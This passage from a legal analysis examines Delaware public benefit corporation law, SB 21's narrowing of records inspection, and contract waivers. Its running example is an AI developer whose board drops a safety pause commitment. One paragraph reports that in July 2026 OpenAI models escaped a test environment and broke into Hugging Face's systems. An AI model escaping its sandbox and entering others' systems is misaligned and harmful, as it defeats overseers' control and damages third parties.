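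In the running example, the safe harbor would very likely protect the four directors the trust elected. They have no financial interest in the deletion, and the company got something in return because it can keep training a model that would otherwise have triggered a pause. The strategic investor's designee is in a weaker position, at least if the investor pays the designee a salary. Because the statute applies to each director's decision separately, one director's conflict should not deprive the others of protection.

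The stockholder would have to challenge how well the directors informed themselves. The best evidence would be minutes showing that the directors discussed only the contract's revenue. Greco and Guarnera advise PBC boards to record in their minutes and other papers that they considered each of the three interests. A careful board will do so regardless of its actual views.

Stockholders can also look at the statement that Section 366 requires a PBC to send them at least every two years. The statement must set out the board's objectives for the public benefit and for people the company affects, the standards for measuring progress, and the results. If the latest statement listed the pause promise as an objective, a stockholder could ask what had changed. But the board chooses the objectives and the standards, so it can leave out a promise it might want to drop.

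Suppose the chief executive had hidden the safety team's memo, and the stockholder persuaded a court that the directors were uninformed. Section 365(c) would probably still shield the directors from damages. The court might reverse the deletion, but the directors could then read the memo and vote for the deletion again. They would have a much stronger defense of the second vote because it would rest on a full record.

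### What does OpenAI's charter require?

OpenAI's charter has a stricter rule for decisions about safety. The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the October 2025 restructuring on the condition that safety take priority over profit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes a charter provision requiring OpenAI Group's board to "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, benefits all of humanity.

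Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) says the provision is in Article III of the charter and calls it a critical requirement. The group regrets that the provision does not explicitly cover other decisions where money and mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

If the charter contained this clause, the board in the running example could not defend deleting the promise by pointing to the strategic investor's contract, but it could still delete the promise if it believed that doing so served the mission. Directors might argue, as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan has, that stopping alone helps nobody. Directors who want the money can usually find a mission-based reason like this, so a stockholder would need emails or minutes showing that money had influenced them.

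The clause's reach is also unclear. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Not For Private Gain (2026) questions whether OpenAI followed the clause in the weeks before the break-in. On June 27, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that it did not have to stop. However, the clause restricts directors, and employees seem to have made many of these decisions. The published facts do not show that the board considered money in any of them. The group adds that OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as "safety and security".

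There is also some doubt about whether the clause is valid. A Delaware charter can change how a board manages the company, but only in ways that don't conflict with state law. Section 365(a) requires a PBC's directors to balance three interests and, unlike Section 365(c), has no exception for charters that require something else. A director accused of breaking the clause could argue that the statute overrides it. A court would more likely uphold the clause, because the statute does not fix how much weight each interest gets and OpenAI's investors hold their stock under a charter that contains the clause.

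### Does a suit over the clause need 2 percent?

No Delaware court has decided whether a suit to enforce OpenAI's clause counts as a suit to enforce the balancing requirement. If it does, stockholders of a private company must together own at least 2 percent of its outstanding shares to sue.

There is a reasonable case that it does. On this view, the clause still governs balancing but sets the weights in advance, so that on safety questions the mission gets all the weight and profit gets none. The clause sits in the article of the charter that states the public benefit. A stockholder who says that directors considered profit is therefore complaining about how they balanced. Delaware has also widened Section 367 over time. In the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) subchapter, the section was headed "Derivative suits". It now covers individual, derivative and "any other type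 of action". A court might infer that legislators did not want small stockholders to avoid the threshold by relabeling the same complaint.

The opposite argument is that stockholders can sue to enforce OpenAI's clause without owning 2 percent. Section 367 covers only suits to enforce "the balancing requirement of § 365(a)", and OpenAI's clause bars directors from balancing. According to the California memorandum, the clause is consistent with Section 141(a), the general rule that lets any company's charter alter how its board manages the business. Section 361 keeps ordinary corporate law in force for PBCs except where the PBC rules differ, and stockholders of ordinary companies can sue over charter violations without meeting the 2 percent threshold.

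The threshold also makes less sense for a rule like this one. Balancing three interests involves judgment, so legislators had a good reason to stop a holder of one share from challenging every decision. Whether directors considered something the charter required them to ignore is a narrower question of fact, which a court can answer without deciding how much safety is worth.

The second argument is stronger, provided the complaint is limited to that question. If the stockholder alleged that the directors had misjudged what would benefit humanity, the suit would look much more like a balancing suit. The directors could also point out that the clause would still be enforceable with the threshold in place, since the OpenAI Foundation owns far more than 2 percent and the attorneys general have their own powers.

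Whether a suit over the clause is a balancing suit affects the directors' defenses as well as the ownership threshold. If it is, directors can also use the safe harbor in Section 365(b) and the limit on bad faith in Section 365(c). If it is not, a director who knowingly broke the clause would probably have acted in bad faith and could owe damages despite exculpation. Defendants therefore have a strong reason to call it a balancing suit, even when the plaintiffs own enough stock to bring one. A cautious plaintiff would try to assemble a 2 percent stake anyway, or wait until OpenAI lists its shares and $2 million of stock is enough.

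### Does an oversight claim avoid the threshold?

A stockholder should not need to own 2 percent of a PBC's shares to bring an ordinary oversight claim. Such a claim enforces the duty of loyalty, which existed before Delaware created PBCs in 2013 and which Section 361 preserves at PBCs. The former employee could therefore bring an oversight claim with 100,000 shares, subject to the usual rules on standing and demand futility.

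The directors would have one serious reply, because Section 365(a) covers how the board manages the company's entire business, and almost any decision could be said to involve balancing. If a stockholder complains that the board neglected the danger the company's models pose to the public, the directors could argue that the complaint is really about the interests of people the company affects. Morrison Foerster's advice that boards should monitor their public benefit as part of their oversight duties makes oversight claims even harder to separate from balancing claims. A claim that the board had no system for tracking the company's effect on humanity might well require plaintiffs who hold 2 percent of the stock.

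But if this argument succeeded in every case, small stockholders of a private PBC could not sue even over embezzlement, and nothing in Section 367 suggests that legislators wanted that. A court would more likely ask which duty the complaint relies on. A complaint about the informed vote to delete the promise is mostly that the board gave safety too little weight, so Funds A and B would have to sue jointly. If the developer instead kept the promise in its framework and the directors knowingly let the company violate SB 53, the complaint would be about lawbreaking. No balance of interests permits that, and the safe harbor should not apply.

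If the board had no system for hearing about dangerous test results, the wording of the complaint would matter more. The former employee should explain how that failure exposed the company to fines, lawsuits and lost customers, without mentioning the benefit to humanity. Adding a separate balancing claim as a fallback would be risky. A court would probably dismiss only that claim, but the directors could cite it as proof that the whole suit was about balancing.

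## What company records can a stockholder now inspect?

A stockholder who has credible grounds to suspect wrongdoing can usually inspect the board's minutes and the materials that directors received for a decision. SB 21 made it much harder to get anything else, such as emails, chat messages or staff memos that never reached the board. In the running example, the board's vote to delete the pause promise should have left records that a stockholder can inspect. If the chief executive had deleted the promise without involving the board, there might be no records that a stockholder could inspect.

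### Inspection before SB 21

Section 220 has long required a "proper purpose", meaning one reasonably related to a person's interest as a stockholder. Valuing one's shares qualifies, and so does investigating wrongdoing if the stockholder has a credible basis for suspecting it. Under the old law, a stockholder who met this test could inspect whatever records were "necessary and essential" to the purpose. The statute did not define "books and records", so judges decided in each case how far an inspection should go.

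Stockholder inspections usually started with formal board documents. In *KT4 Partners v. Palantir* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed an investor to inspect emails as well. Palantir, a data-analysis company that was then private, had handled some of its corporate business informally by email, so its formal records were incomplete. After that decision, stockholders could inspect emails if board-level documents and other records were not enough for their purpose (Perkins Coie, 2025). A company that kept good minutes could therefore usually keep its emails private.

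Even under the old law, access to informal materials was "the exception and not the rule" (Morris James, 2026, describing a December 2025 ruling about The Trade Desk), and a stockholder had to show what was wrong with the formal record. Wright (2026), in *Metropolitan Water Reclamation District Retirement Fund v. Paramount Global*, found such a defect in the records of Paramount's sale to Skydance. Three members of the committee negotiating the sale had left at a sensitive time, and the formal documents described their departure inaccurately. Wright recommended letting the stockholders see the directors' informal materials about the departures, but not the officers'. The ruling's main findings do not mention the clear and convincing evidence that SB 21 requires for such records, so the ruling is a better guide to what makes minutes inadequate than to what the new law allows.

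### The sworn demand

The amended Section 220 applies to demands made after February 17, 2025. Its text, in the Delaware State Senate's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025), sets out a process that a stockholder must follow in order:

1. The stockholder sends the company a written demand under oath that states the purpose of the inspection.
2. The demand must be in good faith and for a proper purpose. It must describe both the purpose and the records with "reasonable particularity", and the records must be "specifically related" to the purpose.
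3. The company has five business days to respond.
4. If it refuses or does not reply, the stockholder can sue in the Court of Chancery.
5. The court can order the company to produce records in nine listed categories, and other records only under two exceptions.

Courts enforce the formalities strictly. In *Floreani v. FloSports* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the denial of an inspection to stockholders who had not waited five business days after their latest demand. McCarter & English's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Strict Enforcement of Section 220 Procedural Requirements* warns that failing to swear to the final version of a demand can also defeat it.

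The stockholder must still own stock when the suit begins. Siyuan Ma, a former employee of the shopping platform iShopShops, sent an inspection demand on December 10, 2025. A merger canceled her shares a week later, and she sued twelve days after that. Wright (2026), in *Siyuan Ma v. iShopShops, Inc.*, recommended denying the inspection because Ma was no longer a stockholder. An employee of an AI developer that is about to be bought may therefore have only a few days to sue for records.

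The requirement of reasonable particularity has proved easy to meet. In *Moran v. Unation, Inc.*, decided in December, Wright (2025) held that a demand is specific enough if the company can understand why the stockholder wants to inspect and what sort of documents to look for. Wright also concluded that the phrase "specifically related" did not change the old rule that each category of records must be essential to the purpose.

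Section 220 sets no minimum holding, so the former employee in the running example can make a demand as easily as the strategic investor. Holders of nonvoting stock can make one too. A contract may purport to waive the right, and the company raised waiver as one of its defenses in Mitchell's *Keesling v. World Class Health, Inc.* (2026). The former employee could also ask for the stock ledger, the company's record of who owns its shares. Finding other stockholders to help reach the 2 percent threshold for a balancing suit would probably be a proper purpose, and the ledger would list Funds A and B and how much stock each owns.

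### Nine categories of records

SB 21 replaced the undefined term "books and records" with this list:

1. the charter, including any agreement it incorporates;
2. the current bylaws, including any agreement they incorporate;
3. minutes of stockholder meetings, and stockholders' written consents, from the past three years;
4. communications to stockholders generally from the past three years;
5. minutes of board and committee meetings, and records of any action they took;
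6. materials provided to the board or a committee in connection with its actions;
7. annual financial statements for the past three years;
8. agreements under Section 122(18) of the Delaware statute, which give particular stockholders certain control rights;
9. directors' and officers' independence questionnaires, in which they disclose ties that could compromise their judgment.

The fifth and sixth categories matter most to someone investigating a safety decision. The statute sets no time limit on either, but Wright limited both to three years in *Unation* to match the period of the alleged misconduct.

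The sixth category covers materials provided "in connection with actions taken" by the board or a committee. This wording is a problem for red-flags oversight claims, which allege that directors received a warning and took no action. If the safety team sent the board quarterly reports and the directors never voted on anything in them, the company could argue that the reports are outside the list. A stockholder could reply that accepting a report, or deciding to leave a policy alone, is an action. The meeting minutes would be available either way and might mention the reports.

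A proper purpose does not entitle a stockholder to inspect all nine categories of records. *Trematerra v. The Affinity Project, Inc.* (Hume, 2025) involved a private company that made software for autistic children. Peter Trematerra had invested $1.5 million. The founder told him for years that large deals were close, and once said that his investment was worth more than four times what he had paid. In 2025 the company offered to buy him out at $4.75 a share, the price he had paid in his last purchase, in 2017.

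Trematerra wanted to value his shares and to investigate whether the founder had misled him. Hume allowed the first purpose but rejected the second because optimistic messages about possible deals were not evidence of wrongdoing. Hume granted five of the twenty-five categories of records that Trematerra requested: the stock ledger, annual financial statements, tax returns, valuations, and documents showing assets and liabilities. The board minutes were on the statutory list, but Trematerra could not see them because they did not relate to valuing his shares. Likewise, a stockholder of the AI developer whose only proven purpose was to value the company would probably learn nothing about the safety vote.

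### When the listed records are missing or inadequate

Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025) describes two exceptions to the general rule that a court cannot order a company to produce records outside the nine categories. The first, in Section 220(f), applies if the company does not have stockholder or board minutes, records of board actions, or annual financial statements. The court can then order the company to produce their "functional equivalent", as far as that is necessary and essential to the stockholder's purpose. Only stockholders of listed companies can get a substitute for missing independence questionnaires, and no stockholder can get one for missing board materials.

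The second exception, in Section 220(g), covers any other specific records. The stockholder must show a "compelling need" for them and prove by clear and convincing evidence that they are necessary and essential. Delaware courts say this standard of proof requires showing that something is highly probable and free from serious doubt. It is much higher than the credible basis standard, so a stockholder can have ample reason to investigate and still fail to get the emails that would resolve the question.

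Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets Senate Bill 21's Amended Books and Records* calls *Unation*, which interpreted these exceptions, the first judicial reading of the new statute, though *Trematerra* came out the same day. Robert Moran was the largest outside stockholder of Unation, an events website, and had been its chief executive. He said the chairman had refused to show him basic financial information even when Moran was running the company. Moran had paid $6 a share, and Unation later sold stock for $3 a share. After resigning in April 2025, he demanded twelve categories of records.

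The chairman rejected the demand and then tried to answer the lawsuit himself, but a company cannot appear in the Court of Chancery without a lawyer. Unation therefore defaulted, and the court treated Moran's well-pleaded allegations as true. Wright inferred that Unation probably had no minutes or financial statements, since it had denied them to its own chief executive, and recommended that Moran see nearly everything he had asked for.

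Wright defined a functional equivalent as a document that contains substantially the same information as the missing record and lets a reasonable reader draw substantially the same conclusions. If the AI developer's board kept no minutes of its vote, emails in which directors explained their votes could qualify. The report first finds that Unation's tax returns, ownership tables and valuation papers were together the equivalent of annual financial statements. It later says that they were not, but still grants inspection of them under Section 220(g).

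For Section 220(g), Wright borrowed a test that Delaware courts use when someone seeks a lawyer's private thoughts about a case. The records must be pivotal to the stockholder's purpose, and the information must be unavailable elsewhere. The stockholder does not have to identify each document by author, date and subject line, since few outsiders could. The stockholder also does not have to prove the compelling need in the demand itself, and can do so later through discovery and trial.

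Wright doubted that "compelling need" adds anything to the requirement that records be necessary and essential. Hume disagreed, writing that "compelling" raises the standard above the "demonstrated need" of earlier cases. Both stockholders still got some records under Section 220(g), but they mainly wanted financial documents, which are easy for a company to find and for a court to connect to the value of a share.

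The exception looked much narrower once a company defended itself against stockholders who wanted emails. In August 2026, Mitchell (2026) ruled in *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc.* on inspection demands about the $12.3 billion sale of Dayforce, a payroll software company, to the investment firm Thoma Bravo. Dayforce had told stockholders that none of its executives discussed future jobs with the buyer before the deal was signed. But right after the announcement, its founder and chief executive, David Ossip, told the press, "I'm going nowhere." Dayforce had also described discussions from closed board sessions that were missing from its minutes.

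Mitchell agreed that the stockholders had a credible basis to investigate but refused to order production of any informal communications. The stockholders relied on *KT4* and later cases that allowed inspection of emails when formal records had gaps. Mitchell held that those cases do not override SB 21's new burdens. The formal documents might not settle when Ossip learned he would keep his job, but they were enough to "frame the inquiry". The lack of separate minutes for the closed sessions did not prove that other records of those sessions existed or were essential.

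This reasoning makes it difficult for stockholders, who must prove the importance of documents they have never seen. It is also hard to reconcile with *Unation*. Section 220(f) applies when a company lacks minutes and does not require clear and convincing evidence. Dayforce acknowledged that some closed sessions had no separate minutes, and the stockholders argued that emails and notes could be the functional equivalent of minutes. Mitchell nevertheless applied the stricter test in Section 220(g).

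The stockholders did win access to the financial forecasts that Dayforce's board had reviewed at four meetings. Mitchell granted access because the forecasts showed what information the directors had when they considered the sale. An AI developer's stockholder could make the same argument for inspecting evaluation results that the board saw before it voted.

Magistrates issued all three rulings. If a party objects to a magistrate's report, a judge of the Court of Chancery reviews it anew. The Delaware judges could still adopt an easier or harder version of the test.

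### What conditions can the company attach?

A stockholder who wins an inspection may still be limited in using the records, because Section 220 lets the company impose reasonable restrictions on their confidentiality, use and distribution. The former employee in the running example might obtain damning board minutes but be unable to publish them, or even show them to Fund A to recruit it for a joint suit. A stockholder could reduce this problem by negotiating in advance for permission to share the records with named stockholders who accept the same terms.

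Stockholders and companies can disagree as much over confidentiality terms as over the records themselves. In *Trematerra*, the two sides nearly agreed on a set of documents before the suit, but not on how Trematerra could use them. He blamed his financial adviser, the founder's brother, for the investment. He complained that the company's draft would have barred him from using documents against the brother even if he had obtained them from another source.

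The company can also redact parts of a document that are not specifically related to the stockholder's purpose. If the stockholder's only stated purpose is to investigate the AI developer's compliance with SB 53, the company might black out the discussion of the strategic investor's contract. The stockholder should therefore also state the purpose of finding out whether the contract influenced the vote.

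Finally, the company can require the stockholder to agree that everything in the company's books and records will count as part of any later complaint on the same subject, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. This matters because a court deciding a motion to dismiss normally looks only at the complaint. Suppose the complaint quotes a slide warning that a model came close to the risk threshold. If the next slide describes new safeguards, the directors can rely on it without waiting for discovery. This prevents selective quotation, but it also lets directors use their own account of events early in the case, since the company wrote the records.

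### Can a stockholder rely on leaks?

A private AI developer publishes little about its board, so a suspicious stockholder may be able to cite only news stories with unnamed sources. A majority of the Delaware Supreme Court accepted such evidence in March 2026 in *Paramount Global v. State of Rhode Island Office of the General Treasurer* (Traynor, 2026), a case about Paramount's sale to Skydance.

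Shari Redstone controlled Paramount through a holding company, National Amusements. Newspapers reported in 2023 and 2024 that she was steering bidders away from Paramount as a whole and toward the holding company, a sale that would benefit her more than the other stockholders. Rhode Island's state pension fund, which held nonvoting Paramount stock, demanded records in April 2024. A magistrate found no credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing. A Court of Chancery judge reviewed the case afresh and disagreed, and the Supreme Court affirmed the judge's decision.

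The court did not hold that a story in a respected newspaper is always reliable enough. It approved the judge's decision because several facts pointed the same way:

- There were 47 articles, with quotations and specific details.
- Paramount's own public filings later confirmed some of the reporting.
- The outlets and the journalists had good reputations.
- Nothing in the articles suggested that they were unreliable, and Paramount relied on similar ones itself.

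Traynor added that the judge could reasonably have reached the opposite conclusion, because the sources were unidentified and some of the reports had no support from other evidence.

All five justices agreed about unnamed sources but split 3-2 over news that appears after the demand. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Bright Line Rules in Section 220* (2026) could be read as saying that they split 3-2 on both issues. The majority held that a stockholder must normally rely on what was known when the demand was made, but that a court may consider later evidence in exceptional circumstances if doing so does not prejudice the company. The dissenters would have required a new demand, to discourage stockholders from suing early in the hope that evidence would turn up.

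The case applied the old version of Section 220, but the part about unnamed sources should still hold. SB 21 kept the proper-purpose requirement, and both Hume and Mitchell still applied the credible-basis test under the new text.

The leak's content would matter as much as its reliability. If SB 53 made the AI developer publish the deletion, a stockholder would not need a leak to prove it, but the deletion alone would not be a credible basis for an inspection. The stockholder would need, for instance, a report that the chief executive hid the safety team's memo or that the investor demanded the deletion as a condition of its contract. One article citing a single unnamed employee might not be enough. Several outlets reporting the same details would be much stronger evidence, especially if the company confirmed some of them. Testimony from the former employee, based on personal knowledge,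 might be stronger still, as far as any confidentiality agreement allowed it.

### Which records are within reach in the running example?

Suppose the stockholder has a credible basis for suspecting that the directors knowingly let the company break the law, or that the investor's contract improperly influenced them. The documents behind the deletion would probably divide as follows:

| Document | How Section 220 treats it | Chance of seeing it |
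|---|---|---|
| Minutes and resolution recording the vote | Listed | Good |
| Slides, memos and evaluation results given to the board for the vote | Listed | Good |
| Routine safety reports on which the board took no action | Arguably not listed | Uncertain |
| Safety team's memo that never reached the board | Needs clear and convincing evidence | Poor |
| Executives' chat messages and raw evaluation results | Need clear and convincing evidence | Poor |
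| Directors' emails about the vote | Need clear and convincing evidence, unless they stand in for missing minutes | Poor if minutes exist, better if not |
| Strategic investor's contract | Listed if the board received it in order to approve it | Good if the board approved it, otherwise poor |
| Directors' independence questionnaires | Listed, but with no substitute at a private company | Good if they exist |
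| Report to stockholders on the public benefit | Listed if sent in the past three years | Good |

The stockholder should be able to read the safety team's memo if the chief executive attached it to the board's slides. If the chief executive withheld it from the board, the stockholder would have to prove that it was essential, probably without having a copy. A news report that quoted the memo, or testimony from the person who wrote it, would help a great deal by showing that a specific document existed.

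The company can also withhold privileged legal advice. In the strongest version of the running example, a lawyer tells the directors that SB 53 requires them to follow the framework. The record of that advice would be the most useful document, but the stockholder could be unable to get it. The minutes might still show that the lawyer spoke to the board about SB 53 just before the directors agreed to continue training.

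Even so, the documents a stockholder can inspect could support a complaint. Minutes showing that directors saw a clear test result and then let training continue would be specific evidence of what they knew. Minutes recording discussion of only the investor's contract would help Funds A and B argue that the board had not informed itself about the other interests it had to balance. The stockholder would have the most difficulty if the records show an apparently careful discussion and the suspected misconduct happened elsewhere.

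### Does it matter who approved the change?

A stockholder can almost always inspect some record of a board vote. The list of available records includes the minutes and the materials that directors received for the vote. If the company kept no minutes, the stockholder can ask for their functional equivalent. At a developer whose board must approve changes to the safety framework, as under Anthropic's May 2025 rules, a stockholder can therefore start with the records of those votes.

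However, a board that wanted to reveal as little as possible would be better off keeping brief minutes than none. Suppose the minutes recorded only that the board "discussed the safety framework and approved the proposed changes". Because minutes would exist, Section 220(f) would not obviously apply, and under *Dayforce* a gap in them would not by itself entitle a stockholder to inspect the directors' emails.

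But directors who keep thin minutes take a risk, because they may need a detailed record to defend themselves, as Boeing's directors did in their second oversight case. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025), companies with thorough and consistent board documents also gain the most from SB 21, since they can produce those documents and resist demands for more.

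If management makes the change alone, the stockholder has a harder task. The only records on the list that come from officers are their independence questionnaires and whatever they gave the board in connection with its actions. If an executive decided to drop the pause promise after a discussion in a chat channel, none of the nine categories would cover the messages. To get them, the stockholder would have to meet the clear-and-convincing test, and the court in *Dayforce* refused access to informal messages between officers and directors about a $12.3 billion sale.

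OpenAI's structure makes this problem worse, because the committee that oversees management's changes to the framework belongs to the OpenAI Foundation. Section 220 can cover the records of a company's subsidiaries, but the Foundation is above OpenAI Group in the corporate structure. An investor in OpenAI Group probably could not demand the committee's minutes as minutes of OpenAI Group's own board, but could ask for anything the committee sent to OpenAI Group's directors in connection with a decision those directors made.

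Still, a lack of board records can be useful evidence. If the AI developer certifies that it has produced all its board minutes and materials about safety for the past three years, and they contain nothing about dangerous test results, the stockholder could argue, as in the Blue Bell case, that the board had no system for hearing about the company's most important risk. The absence of such records would support an information-systems claim against the directors but would not show what the executives knew.

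A stockholder of an AI developer would also want the company's procedures for reporting on safety tests to management and the board. According to Morris James, the court in an inspection case about Amazon ordered the company to produce records identifying its similar procedures for antitrust compliance. Under the new list, an AI developer's procedures would be readily available only if the board had adopted them or received them in connection with a decision.

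### How often do stockholders use inspection demands?

Law firms that advise companies say inspection demands had become too common. Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025), for example, describes a "proliferation of burdensome books and records demands" before SB 21 but gives no number. The frequency is hard to check because a demand is a private letter, which may leave no public trace if the company hands over the records or the stockholder gives up.

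Large mergers can attract several inspection demands at once. Paramount's sale to Skydance led to three inspection cases and three lawsuits challenging the deal. Dayforce received three demands in about five weeks and produced 54 documents before the stockholders went to court. Both were contested sales of listed companies, so they provide little evidence of how often anyone asks a private AI developer for records.

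Inspection suits also take longer than intended. Wright refers to a target of 60 to 90 days, but from complaint to magistrate's report, *Trematerra* took 138 days, *Unation* 181 and *Dayforce* 203. The Supreme Court ruled almost two years after Rhode Island's pension fund made its demand. By then the sale had closed, and a magistrate still had to decide which documents the fund could see. A stockholder of the AI developer could use up much of the roughly three years available for a fiduciary claim before seeing any records.

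### The debate over narrowing

Supporters of SB 21 argue that inspection had become like a lawsuit before any suit was filed. Cooley points out that courts had gone from allowing inspection of formal board papers to allowing emails and texts, sometimes many years old, on very little evidence of wrongdoing. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance says some inspections closely resembled full discovery. A company had to search its executives' messages and pay lawyers to review them, even though no court had found that the stockholder had a valid claim.

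A fixed list could also help honest stockholders. Before SB 21, some companies resisted even reasonable demands, which scholars quoted by Wright called "trench warfare". If everyone knows which records a stockholder can have, a company has less reason to fight over them. The new cases don't show whether the list has reduced these disputes, because companies that comply voluntarily don't end up in court.

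The main argument against narrowing inspection rights is that stockholders still need to know a great deal before they sue in Delaware. Traynor repeated the court's earlier observation that for more than twenty-five years it had encouraged suspicious stockholders to inspect records so they could meet the strict pleading rules for derivative suits. SB 21 reduced what they can inspect without relaxing those rules, and it made demand futility harder to plead at listed companies. Critics can also reply that the old law was less generous than its opponents suggest, since courts treated access to emails as an exception and Paramount's stockholders could not get officers' materials even after showing that the formal record was inaccurate.

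The narrowing probably hinders oversight claims more than it hinders merger challenges. A merger needs a board vote, and the directors usually receive forecasts, advice and draft terms, most of which a stockholder can still inspect. A safety failure can happen entirely below the board, among the engineers who run the tests and the executives who decide what to do about the results. Officers owe an oversight duty too, but a stockholder who suspects that an officer hid a warning can now rarely see the messages that would prove it. Directors have a broader right to inspect company records, but in this situation they may not know there is anything to look for.

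## Can contracts or a move to another state remove these rights?

A contract can take away a stockholder's right to inspect company records, but probably only if the stockholder understood the waiver and agreed to it freely. Contracts do much less to protect directors who act in bad faith. A move to Nevada or Texas can have a larger effect than either kind of contract, because the new state's law determines what stockholders can see, what they must prove and, in Texas, sometimes how much stock they need to sue.

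### Why do option agreements contain waivers?

A private AI developer may have hundreds of current and former employees who own stock, and Section 220 lets any of them demand records. The company may fear that competitors will learn about its finances, or that answering a demand will cost more than the employee's shares are worth. It can't restrict inspection in its charter, because Delaware courts have rejected such limits since the 1920s, including one that limited the right to holders of 25 percent of the stock. Companies therefore put waivers of inspection rights in the contracts that employees sign to receive or exercise their options.

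*JUUL Labs, Inc. v. Grove* (Laster, 2020) quotes a waiver of this kind used by the vaping company JUUL Labs. Employees gave up their Section 220 rights until the company first sold stock to the public, and promised never to sue to enforce them. If the developer in the running example used the same wording, its waiver would end with its IPO.

Delaware courts first ask whether the waiver is clear. Under *Kortum v. Webasto Sunroofs* (2000), a contract must "clearly and affirmatively" express the waiver of a statutory right. David (2024) applied that rule in *Peneff Holdings LLC v. Nurture Life, Inc* to a children's meal-delivery company. Its investor agreement gave "major investors" regular financial information, and the company amended it so that investors lost that status if they or their affiliates sued. One investor stopped getting quarterly reports but kept its right to inspect under Section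 220, because the agreement didn't mention the statute.

The second requirement comes from a case about appraisal, a stockholder's right to have a court value its shares after a merger. Stockholders of Authentix waived that right in a 2008 agreement, signed as a condition of an earlier merger, but sought appraisal in 2017 anyway (Potter Anderson's *Manti Holdings v Authentix Acquisition Company* summarizes the facts). The Delaware Supreme Court (2021) enforced the waiver. It stressed that the stockholders were sophisticated and informed, had lawyers and bargaining power, and received something valuable in return.

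*Manti* left room to argue that stockholders cannot waive inspection rights in advance. The court warned that some rights may be too fundamental to give up, including certain rights "designed to police corporate misconduct", and inspection could be one of them. Laster (2023), in *New Enterprise Associates 14, L.P. v. Rich*, doubted this, reasoning that inspection mainly helps stockholders exercise other rights, and that if they can waive those, they should be able to waive inspection too.

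### Keesling and Bernstein

Thomas Keesling, a health care executive, consulted for World Class Health, a private company with one director. In April 2025 he received a ten-page option agreement with a section titled "Waiver of Statutory Information Rights". He signed it and asked to exercise 5,000 options the next day. The relationship soured, partly because he believed the company had used his other business's results to raise money. The company offered him $200,000 for his entire stake and warned that it expected a lawsuit to cost more than $300,000.

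Mitchell (2026), in *Thomas Keesling v. World Class Health, Inc*, found the waiver perfectly clear but refused to enforce it. Keesling had no lawyer when he signed, and nobody had negotiated the waiver or discussed its effect with him. Mitchell distinguished his accomplishments in health care from experience with investments. Keesling was also unsure what he owned, which inspection can help a stockholder find out.

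Keesling, who represented himself at trial, won only a narrow victory, and the ruling is only a magistrate's report. Three of his four demands failed, two because he did not yet own stock and one because he had not made it under oath. He won access to board papers and financial records but not to emails.

A month earlier, a release had blocked an inspection suit against MyJoVE, a company that publishes science videos. Nikita Bernstein, a co-founder, had learned that the company lent its two directors a total of about $7.1 million. In July 2025 he sold some of his shares back to the company for $2.5 million and released every claim he "ever had or now has" against it. He then asked for records about changes to the board in April 2025. Hume (2026), in *Bernstein v. MyJoVE Corporation*, held that the release barred the suit, even if Bernstein had not known about those changes when he signed.

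Bernstein had negotiated his agreement through a lawyer, and Mitchell relied on that contrast in *Keesling*. But Hume read the release as an ordinary contract that settled past disputes for money, and did not ask whether Bernstein had knowingly given up inspection. The two rulings are easier to reconcile than their results suggest, because in an option agreement the company asks an employee to give up future rights before there is any dispute to settle.

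The release did not stop Bernstein from bringing a derivative suit, because it covered only his personal claims and no court had approved a release of the company's claims. But it did bar an inspection suit, which enforces the stockholder's own right even when its purpose is to prepare a derivative suit. He would therefore have to bring a derivative suit without the records that would help his complaint survive.

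### Would a waiver stop the former employee?

The former employee in the running example would probably defeat a waiver in a standard option agreement, if *Keesling* is right. Skill at testing AI models, like a career in health care, does not show investment experience. The company would answer that someone with $50 million of stock could afford a lawyer. That argument is weaker if the shares were worth little when the employee signed, as they often are at a young company.

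An exit agreement would be more dangerous. Suppose the employee hired a lawyer to negotiate severance and signed a release like Bernstein's. The release should not cover an inspection demand about the board's vote to delete the pause promise if the employee signed before that vote. If the employee signed afterward, the release probably would cover the demand, even if the employee had not yet heard about the safety team's memo.

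Funds A and B would find it harder to escape a waiver, because investment funds use lawyers and negotiate their terms. Waivers may therefore bind the stockholders who can best afford a lawsuit without binding the one most likely to want it. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Bengson v. Elevate RCM Holdings, LLC* describes an August 2026 ruling that enforced an inspection waiver against sophisticated members of an LLC. Someone who invests through an LLC that holds AI stock may thus be unable to see even the LLC's own records.

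### Promises not to sue directors

Some investors go further and promise not to sue. Venture funds had put almost $39 million into the software company Fugue when it ran short of cash in 2021. George Rich agreed to lead an investment of about $8 million, on the condition that the funds support any later sale that met eight criteria. The funds also promised not to sue over such a sale, even for breach of fiduciary duty. They sued anyway after Fugue was sold for $120 million.

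Laster applied a two-step test. The promise had to cover a specific transaction, since a general promise never to sue directors would be invalid, and it had to be reasonable in the circumstances. The funds' promise passed both steps because the funds were experienced investors who could have refused the deal. Laster expected courts to be very skeptical of the same promise in an employee stock grant.

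This promise could bar claims that the defendants had been reckless, or had benefited from a deal they honestly believed was good for the company, but it could not protect anyone who had intentionally harmed the company or its stockholders. The funds had alleged facts that could show intentional bad faith, so their case continued.

An AI developer could ask investors to promise not to sue over changes to its safety framework. A court might well find that promise too broad, because it would cover both an informed vote to drop a safety commitment and a decision to hide a dangerous test result. Even a valid promise would do little to protect directors. Oversight claims already require bad faith, so the claims most worth bringing are largely ones it could not block.

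A court is also more likely to enforce a promise not to sue if other stockholders can still bring the claims. In the Altor BioScience case, two directors left the board in return for stock options and other benefits, and promised not to sue for five years. The Court of Chancery enforced the promise partly because other stockholders remained free to sue. Laster cautioned that having one other stockholder free to sue would not make every such promise reasonable. If an AI developer obtained promises from all its large investors and left only a few employees able to sue, the promises would be harder to defend.

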